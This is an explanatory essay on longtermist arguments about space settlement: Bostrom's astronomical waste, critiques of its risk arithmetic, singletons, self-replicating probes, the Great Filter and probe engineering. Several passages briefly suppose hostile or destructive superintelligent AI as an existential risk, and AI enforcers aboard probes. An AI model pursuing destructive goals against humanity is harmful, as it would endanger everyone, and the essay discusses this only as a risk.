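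Bostrom gave a second estimate, with only biological humans, for readers who doubt an assumption behind the first. If an average star can support 10<sup>10</sup> of them, the supercluster can hold 10<sup>23</sup>, and each second of delay means more than 10<sup>13</sup> (ten trillion) fewer lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, but the rest of the argument works with either.

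### Ćirković's larger figure

Walker (2002), in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, announced an early version of Bostrom's paper and one by the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković as the opening papers of an online symposium. Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, estimated the loss from a century of delay at about 5 × 10<sup>46</sup> lives, hundreds of millions of times Bostrom's figure.

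Ćirković started from physics rather than a computer design. Over a century, the stars of the supercluster give off at least 10<sup>48</sup> joules. Processing one bit of information irreversibly takes a minimum amount of energy, which falls with temperature. At 2.73 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation that fills space, the starlight could power the processing of up to 5 × 10<sup>70</sup> bits. He assumed that a civilization would manage a tenth of that, and divided the result by 10<sup>23</sup> bits per person, the physicist Freeman Dyson's measure of human complexity.

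Bostrom mentioned the result but did not rely on it. He objected that it assumes a civilization could put all the lost energy to productive use, which no known technology comes anywhere near doing, and he wanted a figure that was safely too low. The objection is slightly unfair, because Ćirković had allowed for an efficiency of 10 per cent, as the equations in his expanded version, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, show. But even a tenth of the theoretical maximum is far beyond any known machine.

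A bigger problem is that Ćirković used the figure of 10<sup>23</sup> bits for a whole lifetime, whereas Dyson had calculated it from the heat that a human body gives off in about one second of awareness. A life of 70 years has about 2.2 billion seconds. With that correction, Ćirković's method gives about 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> lives per century, a little less than Bostrom's estimate.

Ćirković concluded that humanity should hurry. He warned that settling space too cautiously could forfeit a substantial fraction of all the experience humanity might have had. He also thought that a species confined to a small region is more exposed to existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of its potential, which would make the loss from waiting even greater than his estimate. Bostrom reached a different conclusion from the same kind of estimate.

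### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom's best-known comparison is that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He did not show the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that a settled supercluster produces value at a steady rate for *T* years, and that settlement succeeds with probability *p*. The expected value is then proportional to *pT*. A delay of *d* years reduces *T* to *T* − *d*, and extra caution raises *p* by Δ. The two effects cancel out when (*p* + Δ)(*T* − *d*) = *pT*, which gives

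*d* = *T*Δ / (*p* + Δ).

If *T* is a billion years and caution raises the chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent, *d* is 10 million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, which makes the acceptable delay longer. A lower initial chance of success also lengthens it. If caution raises the chance from 49 to 50 per cent, the expected value rises by about a fiftieth, and *d* is 20 million years.

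The table uses Bostrom's estimate for simulated people, a billion years of settlement and a chance of success close to 100 per cent.

| Delay | Lives lost | Increase in the chance of success that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 3 in 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 1 year | 10<sup>36</sup> | 1 in a billion |
| 10 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 years | 10<sup>39</sup> | 1 in a million |
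| 10 million years | 10<sup>43</sup> | 1 in 100 |

The number of lives per second cancels out of the comparison, so it does not matter whether the settlers are simulated or biological. Bostrom wrote that even the slightest effect on the chance of settlement outweighs any effect on its date. Strictly, the effect on the chance has to exceed the figure in the last column, but that figure is very small for delays of years or decades.

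EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, reaches a similar result without counting lives. The universe is more than ten billion years old, so its resources are unlikely to be decaying by more than about one part in ten billion a year. A decade of delay would therefore waste perhaps a billionth of what humanity could attain. A 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe in the same decade would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

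Delay can also add risk. Suppose that each year on a single planet carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction and that settlement would end the danger. Settling a year earlier would then be well worth it, almost entirely because it avoids that risk. The time saved would add only another billionth of the future's value. The EA Forum entry argues that new technologies are the main source of existential risk and that people should therefore judge any attempt to speed them up chiefly by its effect on that risk.

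### No vehicle and hardly any deadline

Bostrom's 2003 paper does not mention von Neumann probes, starships or launches. He assumed that an advanced civilization could colonize the supercluster and left open how it would get there. He cited Freitas, but for a book on nanomedicine, and he thanked Hanson for comments without discussing competition among colonists. Ćirković did mention von Neumann probes, describing them as the most interesting means of expansion that earlier writers had assumed, and noted that not even their strongest supporters considered them the only way. Bostrom added probes to his account in later work.

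The 2003 paper's logic implies that the date of the first launch hardly matters. Launching a century late would lose one ten-millionth of a billion years of settlement. If a botched first attempt could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, another century of testing is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of that by more than one in ten million. Distant galaxies also pass out of reach each year, but this loss, which the philosopher Toby Ord later estimated, is also tiny compared with a percentage point of risk.

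The speed of the craft matters more than the launch date. A craft travelling at half the speed of light reaches a galaxy 50 million light years away about 50 million years later than one travelling at nearly the speed of light. If the galaxy would otherwise be useful for a billion years, using the slower craft loses 5 per cent of that time. Waiting a thousand years to develop the faster craft would lose only 0.0001 per cent.

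This patience is safe only for a civilization without rival factions. Bostrom compared futures in which Earth's descendants settle the supercluster early, late or never, but he did not consider which descendants would own it. Hanson's model also left out rival factions.

### If only existing people count

Many people do not think it is a loss when someone who could have existed never does. Bostrom therefore also considered a "person-affecting" utilitarian, whose duties are mainly to people who exist now or who will exist regardless of what we do. This mostly excludes future generations, because almost any action with large effects changes who meets whom and which children they have. A delay in settling the galaxy would change who eventually lives there, so it would not harm the people who do.

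For such a utilitarian, sudden extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of the people alive at the time. Bostrom put the loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then living. That would be a huge disaster, but he placed it on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, reducing existential risk is very important but does not automatically take priority over everything else.

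This changes if some people alive today might live to benefit from settlement. Bostrom thought that breakthroughs in medicine or computing might make that possible, and that nobody should put the chance below about 1 per cent, given the poor record of technological forecasting. Extra wealth soon stops making people much happier, but he argued that extra centuries of life or greater mental powers might continue to do so. If they do, even a 1 per cent chance of billions of years of excellent life has enormous expected value for people now living.

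For a person-affecting utilitarian, speed matters because anyone who dies before the technology arrives gets none of its benefits. About 1 per cent of living people die each year. If everyone alive when it arrives would benefit equally, a year's delay harms existing people about as much as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. The total utilitarian would accept a delay of 10 million years to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, but the person-affecting utilitarian would accept only about one year. Bostrom concluded that the person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of everyone dying in a catastrophe.

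### How "astronomical waste" changed its meaning

The paper's full title is "Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development". An opportunity cost is the value of what one gives up, so astronomical waste, in Bostrom's sense, is the value that civilization loses while reachable resources go unused. This loss is happening now and will continue until settlement is complete, even if everything turns out well.

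Readers tended to remember Bostrom's conclusion about preventing extinction rather than his argument about delay. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a blog post recommending the paper, summarized it as an argument for devoting philanthropy mainly to preventing the extinction of intelligent life. That is a fair summary of what Bostrom recommended, but "astronomical waste", his term for the loss from delay, gradually came to be used for the loss from extinction as well. The EA Forum entry's examples include Carl Shulman, who wrote in 2012 of the astronomical waste to be expected if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal, who wrote in 2019 that extinction itself would be an "astronomical waste". The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for this second meaning.

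The two meanings of "waste" have opposite implications. In the 2003 sense, it is the loss from delaying settlement, which is a reason to hurry, though Bostrom's main point was that this reason is weak. The later sense refers to the loss from never settling space, and he thought avoiding that should take priority over everything else. Quoting 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second as the loss from extinction confuses a rate with a total, which would be about 10<sup>45</sup> lives for a billion years of settlement.

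### Missing lives and distant ones

Most of the argument's ethical assumptions are in its third step. A critic who denies that people have reason to create happy lives can accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still reject his conclusion. Bostrom replies that the conclusion needs only a weaker assumption. Someone might think, for example, that diversity is part of what makes a civilization good, and that another trillion similar lives add little diversity. As long as some other significant part of the good keeps growing with the number of lives, the total value is still enormous. This reply answers only those critics who give extra lives some weight.

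Bostrom also assumed that the lives would be worth living, because a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not do so. In Hanson's model, the habits of the colonists at the front depend on what made their ancestors spread fastest, and those habits need not make for happy lives.

Discounting the future weakens the argument more directly. Economists usually give less weight to benefits the later they come. If a life loses 1 per cent of its weight for each year it lies in the future, a life 10,000 years from now counts for less than 10<sup>−43</sup> of a life today, and even 10<sup>38</sup> lives per century would count for almost nothing by then. Discounting also changes the trade-off between safety and speed. With a discount rate of δ per year, a 1 per cent improvement in the chance of success is worth a delay of about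 0.01/δ years, which is one year at a rate of 1 per cent and 1,000 years at a rate of 0.001 per cent.

Bostrom said that his conclusion could survive some discounting, but this is true only if the rate is far below those that economists normally use. His more important reply is that utilitarians usually reject discounting moral value, because a person's happiness matters just as much if they are born later. He acknowledged in a footnote that utilitarians might have to compromise on this if their actions could affect infinitely many people, but he set that possibility aside.

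### Thorstad on danger that never ends

Someone who gives every life equal weight may still have to discount the future because it may not happen. A constant yearly chance of existential catastrophe reduces the expected value of later years exactly as a discount rate does. The philosopher David Thorstad developed this into an objection that utilitarians cannot dismiss on ethical grounds. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) showed that the more dangerous the future is, the less there is to gain from surviving the present century.

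In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity reaches the end of the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the end of the second with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The whole future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

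Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which includes the value of this century and everything the survivors can expect after it. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. Because *r* cancels out, even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

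Settlement would make later centuries more valuable, and Thorstad also calculated results for a future whose value grows. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in units of *v*. The first two rows are his results, and the last applies his method to value that grows with the cube of time, as it would if settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed through evenly scattered stars.

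| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| With the cube of time | 60 | 74,000 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth makes survival more valuable in every case, but it also makes the level of risk matter more. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, even cubic growth gives a gain of only 60 centuries, far below Bostrom's figures.

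Persistent danger also changes how much the launch date matters. If a risk of 20 per cent per century continues both before and after settlement begins, a 1 per cent improvement in the chance of survival is worth a delay of only about four and a half years. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years holds only if a civilization becomes almost perfectly safe. To have even a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to keep its average risk below about one in two million per century. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that three common errors in calculations of this kind exaggerate the value of reducing risk.

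The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a phrase from Carl Sagan, and that the danger is high now but will fall sharply once people learn to manage their new technologies. Thorstad accepts that this reply could rescue the argument if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If a risk of 20 per cent per century lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, even without growth. If the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of one century, because humanity will probably not reach safety anyway.

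Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how that would make it thousands of times safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts on economic grounds that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology, and that he assumes societies spend as much on safety as they should. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Thorstad does not address the suggestion that advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilization under the control of a single entity.

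### Tarsney on growth and cancellation

Settlement might itself reduce the danger, since an asteroid or a supervolcano can destroy only one planet. The philosopher Christian Tarsney considers this protection limited because it does much less against engineered diseases, war or hostile artificial intelligence. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, he therefore leaves the long-run level of danger open and calculates how low it must be for the distant future to determine what people should do now.

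He compares two ways of giving away a million dollars. Spent on public health in poor countries, the money yields about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spent on reducing existential risk, it slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. To estimate how slightly, Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for those thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by *p* = 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He considers this far too pessimistic and uses it for that reason. The value of the second grant is then

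*p* ∫ [*E* + *S* · *n*(*t*)] *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t*.

Here *E* is the value that people on Earth produce each year, *S* is the value produced each year around one settled star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars that settlers have reached by time *t*. Settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, so within the Milky Way *n* grows with the cube of time. Beyond the Milky Way, stars are scarcer and growth slows before becoming cubic again. Tarsney assumes an average of 300 million people per star, compared with ten billion in Bostrom's biological estimate.

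The last factor, *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, is the probability that nothing has yet cancelled the benefit of the grant. A later catastrophe could cancel it by destroying the civilization that the grant helped to save. The rise of another civilization could also cancel it, if that civilization would have used the same stars had humanity died out. Tarsney calls both "exogenous nullifying events", and *r* is the expected number per year.

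| Nullifying events | Value of the risk grant, with the health grant as 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 7,400 years | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million years | 47 million |

The risk grant does more good if *r* is below about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3 per cent per century. If the risk persists at 20 per cent per century, far above that threshold, the health grant is better. The results change so quickly because the integral of *t*<sup>3</sup>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> is 6/*r*<sup>4</sup>, so while cubic growth lasts, dividing *r* by ten makes a civilization worth ten thousand times as much.

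Without settlement, the risk grant does more good only if *r* is below 0.000000012 per year, a threshold more than 10,000 times stricter than the one with settlement. Tarsney's assumptions for this figure are deliberately pessimistic. If a million dollars could reduce the risk by one in ten billion, and the Solar System eventually supported a hundred times as much value as it does today, the threshold without settlement would be 0.006 per year. The case for reducing existential risk can therefore hold without space travel, but settlement makes it much easier to defend.

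Nobody knows the true value of *r*, and Tarsney shows that this uncertainty favours the risk grant. Suppose there is only a one in a thousand chance that humanity will ever settle the stars, and then only a one in a thousand chance that nullifying events will be as rare as one in a million years. The possible payoff is so large that the risk grant is still worth about 47 times as much as the health grant. This is also the best reply to Thorstad. His result holds for any fixed high level of risk, but if we give even a little credence to a very safe future, that future accounts for most of the expected value.

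The reply relies on very small probabilities. In Tarsney's example, the money has a 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> chance of making any difference to humanity's survival, and most of the expected value depends on further unlikely assumptions. He estimates that the combined probability of the outcomes that determine the result could be 10<sup>−18</sup> or less. Expected value is most disputed as a guide in extreme cases like this one. The concern about small probabilities is much weaker for readers who think that a million dollars could reduce the risk by one in ten million and that large-scale, stable settlement is more likely than not.

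## How probes entered Bostrom's account, 2004 to 2009

Bostrom's 2003 paper put a value on settling the supercluster without saying how anyone would travel there. In essays from 2004 to 2009 he named the vehicle, the von Neumann probe, and proposed a remedy for the race that Hanson had described. The probe was not new to him. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, had already used it to think about aliens. He considered four assumptions:

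1. Primitive life has a significant chance of evolving into a species as technologically capable as humanity.
2. If such a species prospers for a few more centuries, it will probably learn to build von Neumann probes.
3. It can then colonize space cheaply, at perhaps a tenth of the speed of light, and there is a significant chance that it will.
4. If a wave of colonization crossed the Earth's path, we would notice.

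If life had arisen independently on both Mars and Earth, it would presumably be common, and at least one of the four assumptions would have to be false.

Bostrom had little doubt that colonization would take few resources. A civilization could send one probe to another planet in its own system, where the probe would reproduce a couple of times, and the offspring would leave for the stars. He thought safety was a reason to expand, because an aggressive civilization might eventually reach those who stayed at home and turn their planet into building material. He found the eventual death of every sun less persuasive, since it is a reason to move to one other star but not to expand exponentially. He also left open the possibility that superhuman AIs would come to guide every advanced civilization and would all find the same good reason not to colonize.

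### Competition and the singleton

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom asked whether free competition among future minds would preserve anything worth having. He described two ways it might not, even if technology kept advancing. In the first, minds running on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules, because this saves resources, until no conscious minds are left. In the second, conscious minds survive but give up play, art and humour. Humans may have evolved these partly to show off their qualities, and future minds might have more efficient ways to prove what they can do.

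Selection works the same way as in Hanson's model, but Bostrom's version does not need a settlement frontier, because minds running on computers could multiply fast enough to compete for resources at home.

Bostrom's remedy was to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing or restricting the ways of life that would otherwise win. A group that did this alone would only handicap itself, so the policy has to bind everyone. He therefore proposed a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone helps to enforce. A singleton's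 inhabitants could still pursue very different goals.

Bostrom had linked this idea to space since at least 1998. In a mailing-list message that year, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, he wrote that Hanson's colonization race could not happen under a singleton, because it would be globally wasteful. In the 2005 note he wrote that Hanson's model predicts a race that burns up the cosmic commons unless there is a singleton. This claim is stronger than Hanson's result, which leaves open how much the colonists would destroy.

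Under Bostrom's definition, a world government is not a singleton if independent space colonies exist within reach of Earth. One launch by a group outside the government's control could therefore be enough to prevent a singleton or end one. The date of the first launch hardly mattered in the argument about astronomical waste, but here it matters a great deal whether the launch comes before or after the institution that is supposed to govern it. This is a reason to stop others from launching early rather than to hurry.

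Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, but he did not assume it would be a good one. When a country ruins its economy today, its people can leave, its neighbours provide a better example, and a rival may overtake it or force it to reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) adapts the remedy to distances too great for a central government to react in time. If one galaxy conquered another, nearby galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years. The paper proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short universal code wherever the probe lands. The code would forbid colonists from seizing what belongs to others, doing anything that might destroy the universe, or creating suffering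 on an astronomical scale. The AI would also stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the AI on board.

This arrangement would lock in any mistakes in the code, and identical enforcers could all share one fatal bug. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If every probe carries the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing control of every colony at once. With 100 independent designs, losing control of them all is practically impossible, but the chance that at least one design fails rises to 63 per cent. Variety would therefore make things much worse if a single rogue colony could destroy all the others. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the enforcers would enforce only this narrow code.

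A singleton may be less necessary than Bostrom supposed if colonists who care about happiness can race almost as fast as locusts, as Carl Shulman argued on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He added that error correction should keep probes' goals far more stable over the generations than those of living things. Hanson commented that racing first and enjoying the results later would take a lot of foresight and self-control. One reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. If Shulman is right, colonists with decent values can stay competitive without a singleton, though one might still be needed to prevent waste.

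### Two papers called "The Future of Humanity"

Bostrom published two papers titled *The Future of Humanity* in 2009. Only the shorter one, a chapter for a handbook on the philosophy of technology, describes the probes, and it does so in one paragraph. Bostrom writes there that machine intelligence and advanced nanotechnology should make space colonization economical. These technologies would allow humans to build von Neumann probes, and a colonization race might follow. Over time, the resources of the entire accessible universe might be turned into infrastructure of some kind, perhaps matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. From outside, the process might look like a sphere centred on Earth, expanding uniformly at a significant fraction of the speed of light.

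Bostrom cites Tipler for the probes, Hanson's 1998 paper for the race, and *Robot* (1999), a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, for the sphere. Tipler and Hanson had made arguments about aliens, but Bostrom used their ideas to forecast humanity's future.

The ideas do not fit together perfectly, since Hanson's frontier colonists may leave most matter untouched, whereas the sphere uses everything. Bostrom presented each stage only as something that could or might happen. He added that the lives inside the sphere, if any, would depend on initial conditions and on how the system developed from there. He therefore concluded that it is "conceivable" that choices made this century could have extensive consequences, which is a much weaker claim than that the first launch decides everything.

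The main text of the longer paper, *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2007), does not mention self-replicating probes. It says that self-sustaining space colonies might reduce the risk of extinction. It also proposes a "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If the conjecture is right and von Neumann probes are physically possible, somebody will eventually be able to build them, whatever today's governments choose to fund. But Bostrom points out that people may not use a capability they have.

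### One match

In two popular pieces about aliens, Bostrom explained why he expected civilizations to use self-replicating probes. In the first, a BBC radio talk called *In the Great Silence there is Great Hope* (2007), he asked listeners to imagine one probe making ten copies of itself, each of which makes ten more. Within a few centuries, he said, billions of probes could be on their way to all parts of the galaxy. Nine rounds of tenfold copying make a billion probes, so if this takes three centuries, each round lasts about 33 years. At a tenth of the speed of light, a flight to even the nearest star would take longer than that, so much of the copying would have to happen near where the first probe started.

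The second piece, Bostrom's magazine article *Where Are They?* (2008), considered crewed ships that would found colonies and make planets habitable, but called colonization by von Neumann probes "much more likely". Bostrom estimated that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could colonize every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, and that at a hundredth it might take twenty million. If the probes hop five light years at a time, the shorter estimate leaves an average of 50 years for each stop, far less than in Freitas's design. Bostrom did not think the exact numbers mattered, since they are small compared with the billions of years intelligent life takes to evolve.

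He then gave five reasons for doubting that advanced civilizations all stay at home:

1. Life on Earth has spread everywhere that can support it, from arctic ice to radioactive waste dumps.
2. Humans have spread to every part of the planet, and have kept people in orbit at vast expense.
3. Most resources are in space, and a civilization could use them for whatever it values, whether that is a larger population, giant temples or supercomputers.
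4. A civilization that does not want to expand may change its mind after a hundred years, or after fifty thousand.
5. If one civilization never expands, another may, and its probes or descendants will fill the galaxy instead.

He summed up the last reason by writing that it "takes but one match to start a fire".

The first two reasons are fairly weak, because bacteria do not choose to spread and a space station a few hundred kilometres up is little evidence that people will want to settle other stars. The third is a good motive for almost any civilization. The last two are the strongest, since they do not require a typical civilization to want to expand.

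### From one civilization to one launch

The match in Bostrom's image represents a civilization. Applying the argument to humanity requires replacing "at least one civilization will expand" with "at least one group on Earth will launch a working probe". As in Tipler's argument, one successful launch by a government, company or sect could then lead to a settled galaxy. Bostrom had already counted parts of civilizations, such as nations, as possible launchers in 1997.

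It doesn't follow that the first launcher would own the galaxy. For the galaxy to fill up, somebody's probes have to spread, and it makes no difference whose. Suppose that 1,000 groups are each able to launch, and that each independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them launches is

1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 99.996 per cent.

The galaxy will therefore almost certainly be full one day. On average, about ten groups will launch, but if all 1,000 are equally placed, each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of going first. Adding more potential launchers makes it more likely that the galaxy will be settled, but harder to predict which group will settle it.

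Launching the first probes would guarantee lasting ownership only if nobody overtook them, nobody could take an occupied system by force, and their copies kept serving the original sender. Bostrom did not defend any of these claims in his essays of 2007 to 2009. The handbook chapter mentions a race, which implies more than one competitor. In 1997, Bostrom had noted that later, faster craft could overtake and destroy the original colonists.

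His fourth reason also changes when humans launch the probes. A delay of fifty thousand years is negligible in explaining why no aliens have arrived in billions of years, but a much shorter delay could decide which of two factions in the Solar System gets the nearest stars.

### The Great Filter

If one expansionist civilization would be enough to make aliens visible to us, their absence needs an explanation. In 1996 Hanson introduced the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops nearly all potentially habitable planets from producing a civilization that expands into space. Bostrom describes it as a probability barrier made up of one or more very unlikely steps, and asks whether those steps lie in our past or our future.

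The two possibilities trade off. Let *N* be the number of habitable planets in the galaxy, *a* the chance that such a planet produces a civilization at our stage, and *b* the chance that a civilization at our stage later expands visibly. The expected number of expanding civilizations is *Nab*, which is probably not much above 1, since we see none. The table uses the 1997 essay's estimate of 10<sup>10</sup> habitable planets.

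| Chance that a planet reaches our stage (*a*) | Civilizations that have reached our stage | Rough upper limit on the chance of going on to expand (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | none |

Bostrom hoped for the last row, so he wanted Mars to be lifeless. An independent origin of life there would mean that the first step is easy, which would raise the likely value of *a*. A fossil of a complex animal would be worse news, because it would rule out several more steps as the point where most planets fail. He looked for difficult steps among those that seem to have happened only once and took a very long time, such as the origin of life itself and the change from simple cells to cells with a nucleus, which took about 1.8 billion years. Our existence does not show that these steps are easy, since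 any observers, however rare, will find that their own planet succeeded.

A filter in our future would have to stop almost every civilization. Asteroids are poor candidates because some civilizations would escape them, and a collapse lasting a thousand years would only delay expansion. Bostrom thought the most likely candidate was a technology that nearly every advanced civilization discovers and that nearly always destroys it. His list of existential risks includes superintelligent AI with destructive goals, but such an AI would explain the silence only if it did not expand into space itself. The disaster would also have to happen before the first successful probe launch, since the probes could keep spreading without their makers.

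The empty sky is encouraging for the cosmic endowment because it suggests that nobody else has claimed the resources within reach. Ross Andersen, a writer who had interviewed Bostrom, said in an article quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013) that if life is a fluke, "the galaxy is there for the taking". But the empty sky is also worrying, because it would look the same if civilizations were common and almost none of them survived long enough to launch probes. If Hanson's 1998 explanation is right, colonists have already passed through, and the resources may not be as free as they appear. Bostrom thought we would almost certainly have noticed colonists who were not trying to hide, because they might have turned the whole Earth into a giant computer.

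Even if the filter is behind us, humanity may not be safe. The last row of the table sets no upper or lower limit on *b*, and Bostrom wrote that there could be filters both behind and ahead of us.

If most of the filter is ahead, rushing to launch a probe before disaster strikes may not improve our chances, because other civilizations could have thought of this too, and *b* already includes their attempts. In the first row of the table, ten million civilizations reached our stage and hardly any succeeded, though some were presumably cautious and others in a great hurry.

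## Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 calculation of intergalactic settlement

In *Eternity in six hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated that a civilization able to collect most of the Sun's light could gather enough energy in about six hours to send a probe to every galaxy within reach. Bostrom's probes crossed only one galaxy, at about a tenth of the speed of light, and he did not need to specify their mass or how they would stop. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out both for the much longer journey between galaxies.

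Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when they have had so much time and room to arise. They used a human settlement project as a worked example. If people could launch self-replicating probes within a few decades of seriously starting to build, older civilizations could too, including those in millions of other galaxies.

### Two assumptions about future technology

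The method is exploratory engineering, a term Armstrong and Sandberg took from the engineer Eric Drexler. It means working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build, even though nobody can build it yet. Showing that a machine breaks no physical law is the easy part. To judge what people could plausibly build, they relied on two assumptions:

1. In the long run, people will be able to do anything that happens in nature. Cells copy themselves and brains think, so self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence should be possible within a few thousand years, perhaps using modified cells or animal brains instead of ordinary robots.
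2. People can automate any task that they can perform. Size alone is then no obstacle, because machines can build more machines until there are enough for the job.

The first assumption is safest when applied to one ability at a time. Nature has replicators that weigh less than a gram, but none lives on a bare asteroid or has spent a billion years crossing empty space. The probe needs all these abilities at once, and nothing in nature has them all.

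### A replicator weighing 30 grams

Armstrong and Sandberg took Freitas's 500 tons as an upper limit for the replicator, the part of the probe that does the copying. Their lower limit was a proposed molecular assembler weighing about 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup> kg, which nobody knows how to build. They placed the acorn between these limits. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and each can grow into an oak, a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. A replicator on an asteroid would also need legs to reach sunlight, something like roots to extract minerals, and a computer. They settled on a mass of 30 grams for the replicator.

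Information would add little to a probe's weight. A gram of diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom, representing 0 and 1, could hold 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> bits, about 20 times all the data people had stored by the time of the estimate Armstrong and Sandberg used. DNA holds nearly 10<sup>21</sup> bits per gram.

The 30-gram figure is a guess. Armstrong (2018) admitted in *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe* that many people find it ridiculous, though he could not tell whether they think it too high or too low. The acorn is a generous comparison because it falls into soil that already has water and nutrients, whereas a replicator would have to refine its own metals and make its own electronics. Engineers call a machine's ability to make every part of itself from local raw material "closure". In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview with Luke Muehlhauser,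 Sandberg listed better designs with full closure among the studies still needed.

Opinions still differ on how close such machines are. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, describes self-replication as a near-term capability that may arrive before interstellar propulsion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calls full replication a strong and dangerous requirement, and bases its account of expansion on factories that replicate imperfectly. Imperfect replication may be enough close to home, where another factory can supply a missing chip. A probe that lands alone in another galaxy has no such supplier, so intergalactic settlement requires full replication.

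### How to stop

A launcher at home can push the probe up to speed, but there is no matching machine at the other end to catch it. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore gave each probe a rocket used only for braking. If the rocket's exhaust leaves at speed *u*, a probe that starts with mass *m*<sub>0</sub> and ends with mass *m*<sub>1</sub> can change its speed by

Δ*v* = *c* tanh[(*u*/*c*) ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)].

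For a fusion rocket the steps are as follows:

1. Fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen turns 0.375 per cent of the fuel's mass into energy. Because 5 per cent of the rocket is machinery, which it breaks up and throws out as it goes, the effective figure is *η* = 0.00356.
2. The highest possible exhaust speed is *c*√(2*η* − *η*<sup>2</sup>), or 0.0843*c*.
3. To stop from 0.8*c*, ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>) must equal artanh(0.8)/0.0843, which is 1.099/0.0843, or about 13.
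4. The probe must therefore start with about 450,000 times its final mass. To deliver 30 grams it needs 13.6 tons, which they rounded up to 15.

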